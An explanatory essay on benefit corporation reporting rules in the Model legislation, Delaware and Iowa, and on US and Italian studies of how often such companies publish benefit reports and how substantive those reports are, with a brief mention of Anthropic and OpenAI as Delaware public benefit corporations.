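# What benefit corporation reports show about self-assessed impact, and whether such reports could cover catastrophic risk at AI developers

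## What benefit corporations must report

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose legal form requires it to pursue a public benefit and weigh interests besides those of its shareholders. Maryland passed the first American law creating the form in 2010. By the end of 2024, 41 states and the District of Columbia had the form, according to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2025), an annual survey from New York University's law school. No state added it in 2024, and a bill to create it in Mississippi failed for the eighth year in a row. Delaware, whose corporate law other states tend to follow, calls its version the public benefit corporation, or PBC. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both PBCs.

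Every benefit corporation must give its shareholders a benefit report, in which it describes and assesses its own pursuit of its public benefit. Delaware's statute does not call the statement it requires a benefit report, but lawyers do. State law determines whether the report must also be available to anyone else, and how much say the company has in choosing the standard for the assessment.

A B Corp, unlike a benefit corporation, is a company that the nonprofit B Lab has certified, whatever its legal form. The names are similar because B Lab, which began certifying companies in 2007, three years before Maryland's benefit corporation law, went on to lead the lobbying for such laws. According to B Lab's page *Benefit Corporations*, a B Corp needs a score that B Lab has verified and pays fees starting at $2,000 a year, while a benefit corporation's performance is "self-reported" and B Lab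 does not oversee it. Many people confuse the two. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray 2015), a study by a business-law professor at Belmont University, cites a 2013 textbook that wrongly said benefit corporations must be certified.

### Why the form leans on disclosure

The people a benefit corporation exists to help mostly cannot sue it. Most states based their statutes on the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation, which the attorney Bill Clark drafted in cooperation with B Lab. The Model creates a special lawsuit, the benefit enforcement proceeding, but only the company itself and owners above a minimum stake can bring one, so customers, workers and neighbors have no standing.

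Directors' duties also give judges few definite standards to apply. Under the Model, directors must "consider" seven listed interests, including those of employees, customers and the environment. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires them to "balance" the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. In *Social Enterprise Innovation*, Murray (2014) asked two members of Delaware's drafting committee whether "balance" demands more than "consider". One thought it did, and the other thought the difference unimportant. Either way, a Delaware director satisfies the duty by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless it is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

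Supporters of the form therefore consider reporting important. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 1009*, the bill behind that first law, already required companies to send stockholders an annual report and post it online. B Lab says that reports inform the public about a company's overall social and environmental performance and help shareholders and directors do their jobs. It adds that judges may consider a series of reports when deciding whether a company has met its purpose.

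How much this matters depends partly on what the rest of the statute achieves, which is disputed. B Lab holds that a company with a mission needs a different form because law and culture oblige the directors of an ordinary company to maximize returns to shareholders. Joo (2025), in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?*, denies that the law obliges them to do so, because courts defer to almost any business decision that directors make in good faith. In Joo's best example, Occidental Petroleum's board spent $50 million on a museum for its chief executive's private art collection and pledged $35 million more to run it, and Delaware's Supreme Court let the decision stand. Joo agrees with the law professor Michael Dorff that benefit corporation statutes are good "reinforcement tools" and poor "enforcement tools", but concludes more gloomily than Dorff that they let directors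 follow their consciences, which they could do already, and give a false impression of reform.

If Joo is right, a company does not gain permission to do good by becoming a benefit corporation, and the duty to report is one of the few things that still set the form apart. The Occidental case also gives reason to doubt B Lab's hope for judges. The company's own annual reports, which described the goodwill it attributed to the art, satisfied the court. A court that accepts a company's word so readily may do the same with a benefit report. Murray's 2014 article is more hopeful about duties that courts seldom enforce, arguing that people often obey a stated norm because they want to think of themselves as living up to it.

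### Three sets of rules

State reporting rules fall into roughly three groups. Most states follow sections 401 and 402 of the Model. Delaware has its own rules in section 366 of its corporation law. Other statutes combine parts of both, such as Iowa's section 490.1705, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack.

| | Model legislation | Delaware | Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every year | At least every two years | Every year |
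| Recipients | All shareholders, within 120 days of the end of the fiscal year, or sooner if another annual report goes out first | Stockholders | All shareholders, with the same deadline as the Model |
| Publication | On the company's website; a company without one gives a free copy to anyone who asks | Only if the charter or bylaws require it | On the company's website; a company without one gives a free copy to anyone who asks in writing |
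| Filing with the state | Yes | No | No such duty in the section |
| Third-party standard | Mandatory | Optional | Only if the articles or bylaws require one, or the board chooses to use one |
| Audit | Not needed | Not needed | No requirement in the section |

States have left out the Model's filing requirement more often than any other part. Murray's 2015 article lists eleven states and the District of Columbia as requiring filing, with fees from $10 in Arizona to $75 in Massachusetts, and suggests that strained state budgets explain other states' reluctance. The list omits New York, although the *Annual benefit report* section of the New York Business Corporation Law requires companies to deliver a copy to the state for filing when they send the report to shareholders. That wording dates from 2014 at the latest.

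### What the Model asks for

A report under the Model begins with a narrative in which the company describes how it pursued general public benefit during the year and how much of it was created. Illinois law, following the Model, defines general public benefit as "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", which the company must assess against a third-party standard. If the company's articles also name a specific public benefit, such as literacy, the company describes what it did to promote that benefit and how much good resulted.

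The narrative must also describe "any circumstances that have hindered" the creation of either kind of benefit. No other part of the narrative requires a company to report bad news, and this part covers only obstacles to doing good. A company that had done serious harm could list its obstacles truthfully and leave out the harm, unless the third-party standard covered it.

The narrative ends with an explanation of how and why the company chose its third-party standard or switched to a new one. The company then assesses its overall social and environmental performance against that standard. It must use the same standard in the same way as in earlier reports or explain why it has not. This makes one company's reports somewhat comparable from year to year, but it doesn't make different companies' reports comparable, because two firms in the same trade can use different standards and both comply.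 Under the Model, the assessment covers only overall performance, so the company describes any specific benefit but does not score it. New York's statute also requires an assessment of the specific benefit, where a company has one.

The report must also state what each director is paid for serving as a director and disclose any connection between the company and the body behind its standard that might make the choice of standard less credible. Some companies have a benefit director, a board member whose duties include stating each year whether the company kept to its purpose, and the report must include that statement. In New Hampshire, if a benefit director resigns, refuses to stand again or loses the post, and has written to the company about the circumstances, the company must attach the letter to its report. Arizona's list of required items does not mention benefit directors.

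So the quality of a Model report depends heavily on the third-party standard, a set of criteria that an outside body writes and the company uses to rate its own social and environmental performance. Under the Maine Legislature's definition, which is typical, the body must have access to the necessary expertise, consult a balanced range of interests, allow a period for public comment, and publish its criteria. The benefit corporation must not control the body. In 2012, the Model's drafters replaced a more demanding definition of independence with this test.

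Murray complained in 2015 that nobody checks whether a standard meets these conditions. At the time, B Lab's website listed about a dozen standards of varying kinds, including its own free one, and no regulator approved any of them. One company in Murray's research had named a little-known individual as its third-party standard. This may have broken the law, but someone with standing would have had to sue to find out. Murray also objected that the statutes require narrative but never quantities, which gives companies extremely wide discretion over what to report.

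### Delaware's four items

Section 366 is much shorter. The statement to stockholders must include the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects, the standards the board has adopted to measure progress, "objective factual information based on those standards" about the company's success in meeting the objectives, and an assessment of that success.

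Delaware's rule is stricter than the Model on one point, because it requires facts where the Model requires only a description. But the facts need only address standards that the board adopted, which measure progress toward objectives that the board also set. For example, a PBC's charter might name clean drinking water as its benefit. The board could set an objective of installing 500 filters, adopt the number installed as its standard, report 520 and declare the year a success. Every sentence in the statement would be true, and it would contain all four required items with respect to water, even if no household's water became cleaner.

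Under the Model, a company chooses which outside body's criteria to use and then scores itself against them. In Delaware, a PBC's board can also write the criteria, so no outsider has to be involved at any stage. Delaware law lacks the Model's item on hindrances and its consistency rule, so a board can drop an embarrassing measure from one statement to the next without giving a reason.

The charter must identify at least one specific public benefit, but even this requirement can be applied loosely. Murray found an attorney who had copied the Model's phrase about general public benefit into a Delaware charter as the "specific" benefit and left the details to the bylaws. The Delaware Secretary of State was allowing this in 2013. The statutory definition of a public benefit is also broad. It includes a "reduction of negative effects" as well as positive effects, so a company may adopt the prevention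 of harm as its purpose and report on that.

Iowa follows Delaware on what the report contains and the Model on how it is published. The board sets objectives and adopts standards, and the company assesses its success, gives the basis for the assessment, and posts the result on its website every year. Unlike Delaware, Iowa does not require objective facts.

### No audit, and perhaps a ban on one

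None of the three families provides for verification, a check of the reported facts by someone outside the company. Under the Model, neither the report nor the company's assessment of its performance "needs to be audited or certified by a third party". States have copied this sentence with small changes in wording. In the Arizona Revised Statutes' *Preparation of annual benefit report* section, for example, neither document "is required to be audited or certified by a third-party standards provider".

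New Hampshire made a larger change. The *Preparation of Annual Benefit Report* section of the New Hampshire Revised Statutes, in force since January 2015, provides that neither the report nor the assessment "shall be audited or certified by a third party". Read literally, that forbids an audit. The legislature seems unlikely to have intended this, since the same section makes companies disclose their ties to the standard-setter and attach the letters of departing benefit directors. It probably reworded the Model's "needs to be" carelessly. But the sentence is still the law, and a New Hampshire company that wanted an outside check on its report would have reason to ask a lawyer first.

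### The argument over Delaware's flexibility

Delaware law requires a PBC to send its stockholders a statement at least once every two years, but doesn't require it to publish the statement. A company's charter or bylaws can require more, such as more frequent statements, publication, a third-party standard or regular certification. A PBC therefore owes the public a report only if its own governing documents provide for one. Many people believe that a PBC must publish a report every year, and B Lab's comparison page probably contributes to this mistake. Its table shows benefit corporations publishing a report against a third-party standard, with an asterisk leading to a note that Delaware requires neither publication nor such a standard.

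In practice, young companies do the minimum. Cooley GO, the law firm Cooley's guide for startups, which the firm last reviewed in June 2026, says early-stage private PBCs send their reports only to stockholders. Some reports are formal notices, while others are informal letters from the chief executive or slide decks for investors. A company that incorporated on March 1, 2025 has until March 1, 2027 to deliver its first report. Larger PBCs often include the material in a public sustainability report. Cooley warns that a misleading report can bring legal liability even when only stockholders read it. That gives companies some reason to be accurate, but the threat works only if a stockholder notices the problem.

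B Lab disliked Delaware's reporting terms from the start. It had negotiated over the bill for eighteen months and celebrated when it passed in July 2013, but its co-founder Jay Coen Gilbert said he hoped Delaware would eventually adopt public, annual reporting. Its policy director, Erik Trojian, told Murray that the law's biggest problem was the lack of a third-party standard. When Colorado set out to copy Delaware's statute, B Lab pressed for the Model's reporting rules instead and largely got them, though Colorado's text did not state how often a company must report or clearly require every company to use a standard. B Lab had its own interest in these rules because it provided the dominant standard. Murray considered this conflict mild because B Lab lets companies use the standard for free and no statute requires them to buy its certification.

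The main arguments for Delaware's approach concern the cost of reporting and the variety of benefit corporations. In a 2014 article, Murray placed the law in a Delaware tradition of letting companies write their own terms. He welcomed most of its flexibility and doubted whether standards and public reports were always worth what they cost. Most benefit corporations are small, and Cooley similarly says that startups can begin with a simple report and adopt established frameworks as they grow. Benefit corporations also work in so many industries that any fixed list of measures would suit some of them badly.

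These are decent reasons for letting a small company choose its own measures, but much weaker reasons for keeping the result private. Once a company has written the statement for its stockholders, posting it online costs very little, and the Model already lets companies remove directors' pay and any financial or proprietary information from the public copy. Iowa's law shows that a state can let the board choose its measures and still require it to publish the results.

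Murray's position had changed somewhat by 2015, after a search for the reports that companies in four states were required to make public. Murray now wanted companies to file their reports with the state, with real penalties for those that failed to report and some oversight of the standards. Murray still opposed detailed rules, which might stifle firms and weaken their motivation, and proposed instead that each company or its standard-setter choose at least a few quantities to report and keep them for perhaps five years. Murray preferred that the standard-setter choose, because companies using the same standard would then report the same figures. Murray also suggested that the smallest firms, those with annual revenue below $1 million or even $100,000, might be exempt.

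## How many benefit corporations publish a report

Most benefit corporations do not appear to publish a report. Murray could find one for only 8 of 100 active companies in July 2014, and a 2019 study of 1,530 companies also found that most had not published one. The main evidence from after 2020 comes from Minnesota, which collects the reports and withdraws benefit status from companies that fail to file. Nobody can give a national rate, because no complete list of benefit corporations exists and Delaware's public benefit corporations can meet their reporting duty without publishing anything.

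### Murray's search in four states

Murray chose Virginia, New York, California and Hawaii because they were the only states that had a benefit corporation law in force before 2012 and gave out companies' formation dates for free. By the end of 2012, 123 benefit corporations had formed in those four states. Under the Model's 120-day deadline, even a company that formed on the last day of 2012 should have finished a report by about the end of April 2014, so by July at least one deadline had passed for every company in the sample.

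Murray searched every page of each company's website. If a company had no website, Murray wrote to its managers or its registered agent by email or LinkedIn. Murray sent all the messages within one week, because people in this small field talk to one another and might have rushed out reports after hearing about the study.

Murray expected 30 to 60 percent of the companies to have a report, but far fewer did. Murray based this guess on compliance rates for two tax forms: an estimated 60 percent for Form 1099, on which businesses report certain payments, and 42 percent among small corporations for Form 8300, on which they report large cash receipts.

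| State | Formed by end of 2012 | Dissolved, merged or inactive | Still active | Active with a website | No website and no reply | Had a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 81 | 9 | 72 | 56 | 14 | 5 |
| Hawaii | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| New York | 18 | 2 | 16 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Virginia | 20 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 123 | 23 | 100 | 76 | 22 | 8 |

Eight of the 100 active companies made a report available, a rate of 8 percent. Of the 24 active companies without a website, two replied to a request for their report, and both said they had not produced one. The other 22 did not reply. Excluding those 22, the rate is 8 out of 78, or about 10 percent. Murray preferred the lower figure because the law requires a company with no website to give its report to anyone who asks, so a company that ignores a request breaks that rule whether or not it has written a report.

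Whether the reporting rate is 8 or 10 percent makes little difference. Even if all 22 companies that didn't respond had finished a report, the total would be 30 out of 100, the bottom of the range Murray expected. The counts are too small for the differences between states to mean much. New York had three reports, and the 12 active companies in Hawaii and Virginia had none.

### What a website search can miss

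Murray's search counted only published reports, and some companies may have written reports without publishing them. A company that sent its report to shareholders but never posted it would count as a failure. It would have broken the publication rule, but its board would have done the self-assessment and its shareholders would have seen the result.

Murray may also have missed reports that companies filed with New York State but never posted on their websites. New York required companies to file their reports, but Murray believed that none of the four states did, and so saw no archive to check.

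It can also be unclear what counts as one company's report. Patagonia Works, the parent of the clothing company Patagonia, published a single report for four benefit corporations it owned. Murray found nothing in the statutes that allows this, and the Model's drafter, Bill Clark, agreed that each subsidiary must write its own. A researcher could count that document as four reports, one or none, depending on how strict they are. Singularity Education Group had a two-page benefit report and a separate 37-page impact report, and Murray considered both. Someone searching less thoroughly might have found only the longer one and not recognized it as a benefit report.

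These problems mostly make the measured rate too low, but Murray also raised it by counting any benefit report, however thin. The winery Nella Terra Cellars qualified with two pages, and the law firm Rimon with three. Counting only complete reports would have left fewer than eight companies.

Murray also had a fair answer to the worry about missed reports, which is that an ordinary shareholder or customer is unlikely to find a report that someone reading every page of the company's website missed. So 8 percent is close to the right figure for how many of these companies had a report the public could find in 2014. It is a weaker guide to how many boards had assessed their own performance in private.

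### A larger search, and a state that collects reports

Wilburn and Wilburn (2019), in *Benefit Corporations: An Analysis of Social Benefit Reporting* (*Business and Professional Ethics Journal*), studied a much larger group of 1,530 benefit corporations that B Lab and the state of Minnesota had identified. They looked for a report on each company's own website. Most of the companies had no published report, and many had no website.

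The Wilburns did find some excellent reports, which came from companies that had paid attention to social responsibility before they became benefit corporations, or that had been certified B Corps. Murray's eight reporting companies fit this pattern fairly well. Murray lists five as B Corps, although one was certified only in January 2015, after the search. Greyston Bakery had been certified since June 2008 and the software firm Singlebrook since March 2009, before any state had a benefit corporation law. Companies like these would probably have published something about their social performance under any legal form, so their reports are weak evidence that the statutory duty works.

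The Wilburns' sample probably leaned toward more committed companies, since B Lab is more likely to know of a company that has been in touch with it. If so, their result overstates the share of all benefit corporations that publish a report. But Minnesota puts companies' reports on a state website, and a search of the companies' own sites would miss any that appeared only there.

Horton (2019), in *Rising to Their Full Potential*, similarly doubted whether benefit corporations could be relied on to "prepare a benefit report at all". Horton referred readers to an appendix in Verheyden (2018), *Public Reporting by Benefit Corporations*, for a fuller comparison of the states' disclosure rules. Verheyden's article covers why the reports matter, whether companies comply and what should change.

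Minnesota has produced the best data since 2020. Minnesota law requires the secretary of state to revoke a company's benefit corporation status if it has not filed its report within 90 days of the due date. David Lucas, a management professor at Syracuse University, chose to study Minnesota because it is the only state that effectively enforces reporting, according to Connor's *Case Studies in Industry Self-Regulation*. It describes Lucas's early results, which covered filings from 2016 to 2022. *Mandatory ambiguity* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Business Research*, analyzes every report that Minnesota's benefit corporations filed from 2016 to 2024.

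The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Public Benefit Corporation Annual Reports 2023* (2023) lists 101 companies that filed reports on their activities in 2022. Many appear from their names to be small local businesses, such as Butter Bakery Cafe, Element Boxing and Fitness, and Lovejoy's Bloody Mary Mix. Lovejoy's also appears in the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Public Benefit Corporation Annual Reports 2025* (2025), which covers activities in 2024. Minnesota is a medium-sized state, yet Murray had found only eight reports in four states that included California and New York. The populations were different and the counts were nine years apart, but the contrast makes it hard to believe that small companies are unable to report.

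Minnesota's figures don't show a compliance rate of nearly 100 percent, because a company that doesn't file soon loses its benefit corporation status and drops out of the count. Nine of the 101 companies on the 2023 list are labeled "reinstatement", which suggests that they lost their status and regained it. Others may have lost it and never regained it. Calculating the rate for one year would require knowing how many companies owed a report at the start, including those whose status the state later revoked.

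### How many companies there are to count

Outside Minnesota, the number of companies that owe a report is uncertain. Horton knew of no comprehensive database of benefit corporations and conservatively guessed that the United States had "thousands". An earlier estimate put the total at one thousand, and Oregon alone listed 242 in January 2018. In January 2020 the Conference Board, a business research group, published a count by the sociologist Ellen Berrey, which it called the most comprehensive available. In *Organizational Characteristics of US Benefit Corporations*, Berrey (2020) also studied which companies adopt the form. She concluded that the legislation serves a subset of firms and has not upset the dominance of shareholders' interests, although its supporters promised it would.

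A better count is now under way. For *The Corporate Census* (2025), Verstein built a database of almost every business formation in the United States that lists benefit corporations as a separate category. In *A New Census of Corporations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Verstein describes having to "buy and beg" for data state by state before continuing the project with OpenCorporates, a company that lobbies and sues reluctant states to release their records.

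The Grunin Center has been checking Verstein's figures against public records, and its survey for 2025–2026 gives the first results. The center could verify public data in 13 jurisdictions, which together had close to 7,000 benefit corporations, including more than 3,000 in Colorado and more than 2,000 in New York. In 16 other states, including Delaware, Florida, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Texas, the researchers found individual benefit entities but no comprehensive public list. Some of those states sell the data, and others have registries with limited search tools. Alabama was the only state with benefit corporations where the center's total had so far matched Verstein's.

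Even the verified figure includes many companies that may no longer be operating. As of April 2026, only about 1,000 of Colorado's roughly 3,000 benefit corporations were in good standing, which broadly means they were up to date with required state filings and fees. A company can lose good standing because its owners have abandoned it, in which case nobody is writing its benefit reports either.

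The measured rate depends on which companies are counted. Suppose that 300 Colorado companies published a report this year. That would be 10 percent of the 3,000 names on the list, but 30 percent of the 1,000 companies in good standing. Murray partly corrected for this by removing the 23 companies that state records showed as gone. Had they stayed in, the rate would have been 6.5 percent. But some of the 22 companies that never replied may also have been close to dissolution, as Murray acknowledged, and the many companies without websites in the Wilburns' study raise the same doubt.

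Counting only companies in good standing also has a drawback, because it selects for the more careful ones. Owners who neglect their state paperwork are probably more likely to neglect the benefit report too, even when the business is still trading. It is best to publish the rate both for all companies and for those in good standing, as Murray's figures allow.

The national total also depends heavily on whether researchers count limited liability companies or only corporations. Oregon's public database shows more than 3,000 limited liability companies that have designated themselves benefit companies, far more than the Grunin Center found in any other state. The center does not know whether the form is more popular in Oregon or just easier to see there.

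### Why Delaware's rate is out of reach

In Delaware, the number of public benefit corporations (PBCs) is easier to find than the number of reports they publish. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026), a study of venture capital investment in PBCs, uses registration data from the state's Division of Corporations. By the end of 2024, Delaware had registered 5,588 PBCs that were corporations and 513 that were limited liability companies. These totals include every PBC ever registered, so the number still operating must be smaller. New registrations of corporations peaked at roughly 700 in 2020 and fell to about 400 in 2023.

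The total is large compared with the Grunin Center's 7,000, which did not include a count from Delaware's registry. Adding the two figures could count a Delaware PBC twice if it has an office in another state, because some states' registries don't make clear whether a company was formed there or only does business there.

With a list of names, a researcher could search the websites of all 5,588 corporations and count how many choose to publish a report. That count would not show how many comply with the law, because a PBC that sends its stockholders a statement every year but posts nothing online would look the same as one that has never written a statement. The two-year cycle also means that some PBCs would be counted as not reporting before their first statement was due. A PBC formed in mid-2023, for example, had until mid-2025 to deliver its first statement, so a search at the end of 2024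 could have found nothing.

Researchers could learn more by surveying stockholders or asking PBCs to share their statements in confidence, but the companies most willing to take part would presumably be those that have statements to share. Because PBCs have no duty to publish or file their statements, researchers would have no record to check the answers against.

### Why companies do not report

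Murray suggested three reasons why companies don't report: they and their lawyers don't know the rules, small firms have few resources, and little happens to a company that ignores the duty. The evidence for the first is mostly anecdotal but believable. The benefit corporation form was new in 2014, and even corporate attorneys might not have heard of it. A representative of Farm from a Box, which Murray contacted, said the company had not completed a report because it was "in pilot mode without revenue yet". No statute excuses a company for having no revenue, so the answer suggests that the company did not know this, and perhaps that it thought reporting was for established businesses.

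Cost is also a plausible reason for not publishing, since about a quarter of the active companies in Murray's sample didn't have a website, let alone regular legal advice. But a report could be two or three pages long and still count in Murray's study, and B Lab offers its standard for free. Although a thorough assessment of a company's effects on society might be expensive, most companies had not published even a brief one, which needn't cost much.

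The lack of consequences seems to explain more than the other two causes. According to Murray, none of the four states had an express penalty for failing to report. In Minnesota, a company that doesn't file loses its status, and bakeries and counseling practices manage to file every year. Losing the status also alerts owners who didn't know about the duty. Murray also cites a British regulator that oversaw more than 10,000 community interest companies, a form of social enterprise, with a small staff and a budget below £300,000. Almost all of those companies reported.

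*Mission Possible?* (Cianos, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of California, Santa Barbara, draws on 12 interviews with founders, executives and general counsels of companies that were early to become benefit corporations. The interviews focused on funding and daily operations, so they bear on reporting only indirectly. Cianos hypothesizes that the legal form does not significantly change a company's behavior or encourage people inside it to hold one another to account, while B Corp certification does both. Many of the participants worked at companies with both the legal form and the certification, so they could compare the two.

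Twelve interviews can't establish this for benefit corporations in general, and Cianos does not claim that they can. Still, the interviewees were prominent early adopters, who had more reason than most to take the legal form seriously. If it changed little in their daily work, an owner with three employees could easily forget the annual report. A company that wants certification has to satisfy B Lab, but in most states nobody will follow up with an uncertified company that misses the deadline for its benefit report.

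### Whether the findings carry over to a large company

Murray's sample was mostly young and small businesses, so its 8 percent reporting rate would be a poor forecast for a company with thousands of employees and a legal department. Such a company knows about the duty to report, has revenue and can easily pay for a report. Of the causes Murray proposed, only the lack of a penalty fully applies to it.

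The limited evidence on larger companies points the same way. Murray noted that larger benefit corporations such as Patagonia and Greyston Bakery did produce reports, and Patagonia's ran to 43 pages. These examples are only suggestive, because Murray did not say how many large companies were in the sample or how many of them had no report. The Wilburns offer a more useful comparison, noting that more than half of the companies in the S&P 500 and the Fortune 500 publish social responsibility reports. Most of those companies are ordinary corporations, which are not required to write a benefit report. If large companies without this duty report more often than small companies with it, size and public attention probably affect reporting more than legal form does. This explanation also fits the public sustainability reports of larger PBCs, which Cooley GO says often follow frameworks such as the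 Global Reporting Initiative's.

Delaware's PBCs also include unusually many companies with professional investors. Chen and Mezzanotti found that 11.2 percent of PBC startups raised venture capital within three years of their founding, compared with 5.6 percent of other Delaware startups. Of the companies that converted to PBCs and received venture capital, nearly 80 percent converted after the first investment, when the investors could usually have vetoed the change. These investors can ask for the statement and are likely to notice if they don't receive it. But most PBC startups had raised no venture capital after three years, and many of those may resemble the companies in Murray's sample.

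Even a well-advised company may not comply strictly, as Patagonia's combined report shows. It also may not publish its report, since Delaware requires a PBC to send the statement only to its stockholders. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, an empirical study, argues that significant limitations in the statute's default rules weaken a company's commitment to its public benefit. Unless a PBC's charter or bylaws require publication, later directors can stop publishing.

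Anthropic and OpenAI are extremely large companies, with a combined value of more than $1.8 trillion in June 2026, so neither could plausibly claim that it didn't know about the reporting requirement or couldn't afford to meet it. It would be surprising if either failed to produce the statement that Delaware requires. Murray's count can't be used to predict whether the public will see it, because all four states in that study required publication.

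## What the reports contain and whether they can be compared

Most companies use their benefit reports to describe what they did during the year. Fewer include many figures, fewer still admit to a failure, and very few try to show that their work changed anyone's life. The evidence comes from one study of early American reports and a larger group of studies from Italy, which adopted its own version of the benefit corporation in 2016.

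### Early American reports

Researchers use content analysis to study what reports contain. They list things to look for, such as a figure, a target or an obstacle, and record, or "code", which of them each report includes. Two people often code the same reports separately and compare results, because they may disagree about whether a statement is a specific target or a vague promise. Another team could check the resulting counts, but the method can't establish whether a report is true, because an invented number receives the same code as a real one.

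In *Designed by law*, Cetindamar (2018) used this method on the charters and benefit reports of American companies that became benefit corporations between 2010 and 2012. Cetindamar started with 433 companies listed on a website run by B Lab and checked them against state records. Some were missing from the records and others were not benefit corporations, which left 151. Cetindamar and a doctoral student coded the documents independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

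They sorted the purposes in the charters into seven categories that the laws use, such as health, the environment, and the arts and sciences. Only 83 of the 151 charters clearly stated a purpose, and the other 68 left that part blank. Many of the statements were a sentence or two long. Cetindamar considers the blanks a critical failure of enforcement. That seems too harsh on some companies, since naming a specific benefit is optional in states such as New York, as Horton points out. But a blank makes a company's report harder to judge, because a reader can't tell what the company set out to do.

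Cetindamar studied 34 benefit reports, finding 15 on the companies' websites and obtaining the other 19, which were not online, by email. Cetindamar gives the 34 as 27 percent of the companies that could have reported, but the study's own table shows 106 companies still active, which would make it 32 percent. Half of the reports were no longer than five pages. About a quarter (roughly eight reports) contained only general statements, 32 percent (about eleven) had some data, 29 percent (about ten) had some data and some detail, and 14 percent (about five) had detailed descriptions with rich data.

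Roughly three quarters of the reports had at least some data, but a single donation could count as data. Twenty-three of the companies used B Lab's standard, and Cetindamar observes that certified companies tend to reuse their B Lab submissions as their benefit reports. The version on B Lab's website is mainly a score, which doesn't show whether the company delivered the benefit its charter promises.

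### Italian reports

Italy's benefit corporation law is similar enough to the American one for Italian reports to be useful evidence. An Italian benefit corporation must attach an impact report to its annual accounts and post the report on its website, if it has one. In the report, the company must describe its goals, its actions and any obstacles, and use an outside body's standard to assess its impact on governance, workers, other stakeholders and the environment. It must also set new goals for the following year, which the American Model does not require.

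*Organizations with Impact* (2020) examines the 47 reports its author could find on the websites of 192 Italian companies in July 2020. Most were narratives with few numerical indicators. Forty-two contained new goals, as the law requires, but several of these were only generic commitments. Some companies presented the purpose clause from their charter as their goals without saying how they planned to pursue it. The reports had no common set of indicators, so the author judged their comparability very low.

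The author also scored each report out of 40, giving up to four points on each of ten indicators. Reports that followed an outside reporting standard, such as the Global Reporting Initiative's, scored significantly higher than the rest. Reports from companies that used an outside standard, nearly always B Lab's, only to rate their impact did not. This makes sense, because a reporting standard sets out what to disclose, while a company can print an impact score with no explanation. Only two companies gave their scores for the separate areas that B Lab assesses. However, one of the ten indicators was the use of an outside standard, so part of the gap between reports that followed a reporting standard and the rest may come from the scoring itself.

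The largest of these studies is Riso, Cantele and Bracci (2025), in *Sustainable but Not Accountable*. They searched in May 2023 for companies that had become benefit corporations by 2021, found 171 reports, and scored each sentence that dealt with any of 25 topics, such as wages, suppliers or water use. A sentence earned one point if it was purely descriptive, two if it contained a number, and three if it contained an amount of money. A report with seven descriptive sentences, two with numbers and one with an amount of money, all on relevant topics, would average (7 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3) / 10, or 1.4.

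Riso and colleagues then rescaled these averages so that the least numerical report scored 0 and the most numerical scored 1. The mean was 0.29, and they concluded that the information was largely qualitative. They also found that companies wrote much less about future objectives than about results, and that many sentences covered none of the 25 topics.

Their overall quality index, which averages four such measures, had a mean of 0.273. They call this low, but the index can only rank the 171 reports, not show how good they are in absolute terms. One of the four measures is whether a company disclosed more than its size and industry would predict. Companies above the prediction offset those below it, so this measure averages about zero however good the reports are, which pulls the index down. The other three measures are relative to the best and worst reports in the sample. The separate findings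 about numbers and goals are more informative.

The most recent figures come from the consultancy Goodpoint, which reviewed the reports of 120 Italian companies around the law's tenth anniversary. D'Angerio summarizes the results in *Benefit societies, is it an identity crisis after 10 years*, an article for the newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*. Sixty-five percent of the companies used performance indicators for their activities and results, 23 percent gave a careful narrative without indicators, and 3 percent reported only in general terms. The remaining 9 percent assessed the change they had produced for the people affected.

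| Study | Reports | Figures | Future goals | Obstacles or failures | Views of people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cetindamar | 34 American, from companies that adopted the form in 2010–2012 | About three quarters had some data | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |
| *Organizations with Impact* | 47 Italian, online in July 2020 | Few indicators, mostly narrative | 42 of 47, several of them generic | 11 of 47 | Very few explained how they consulted anyone |
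| Riso and colleagues | 171 Italian, from companies listed in May 2023 | Mostly descriptive | Much less space than results | Not coded | One of the 25 topics, with no separate count |
| D'Angerio, on Goodpoint's review | 120 Italian, about ten years after the law | 65 percent used indicators for activities and results | No figure | No figure | 32 percent analyzed which issues mattered most |

The use of indicators may have grown since 2020, but the samples differ too much to be sure. Goodpoint's sample included large and listed companies, and *Organizations with Impact* found that company size was the only characteristic associated with better reports.

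The numbers are also concentrated in the environmental sections. *Substantive or Symbolic* (Ferraro, Rubino and colleagues, 2026) examined the 2022 reports of 74 Italian B Corps and found that these sections were often detailed and quantitative, while those on workers, customers, communities and governance were mostly descriptive. A likely reason is that companies already have environmental figures from electricity meters and waste invoices, but must collect new data to learn whether they have helped a neighborhood.

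Other Italian studies report similar weaknesses. *Le società Benefit in Italia*, which covers 305 companies, found that the large majority produced short reports without a clear plan for putting their common benefit into practice. *Assessing the Italian Benefit Corporation disclosure* (Palladino and Del Giudice, 2022) found a formal commitment to disclosure with little planning behind it. The typical company may do worse than these studies suggest, because researchers can only code the reports they can obtain. Most companies in the two studies by Riso and colleagues and in *Organizations with Impact* had no report online, and those with little to show were probably less likely to publish one.

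### What the reports leave out

Some reports omit information that the law requires. Goodpoint found that 13 percent of the companies in its sample did not state their common-benefit purposes in the report, although their charters did. In the United States, Horton found one benefit corporation whose report was just a link to its B Lab assessment, which lacks the narrative that most statutes require. Anyone with a copy of the statute can check for such omissions.

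Omitted bad news is harder to detect. Thirty-six of the 47 reports in *Organizations with Impact* contained nothing about obstacles. A company that met all its goals would have no obstacles to report, so an omission doesn't prove that a company broke the law, but it is unlikely that all 36 companies met every goal. The best reports in the study listed each goal, the company's progress towards it, and the reason for any shortfall. The largest study, by Riso and colleagues, had no code for obstacles, so it can't show how often companies admit to failure.

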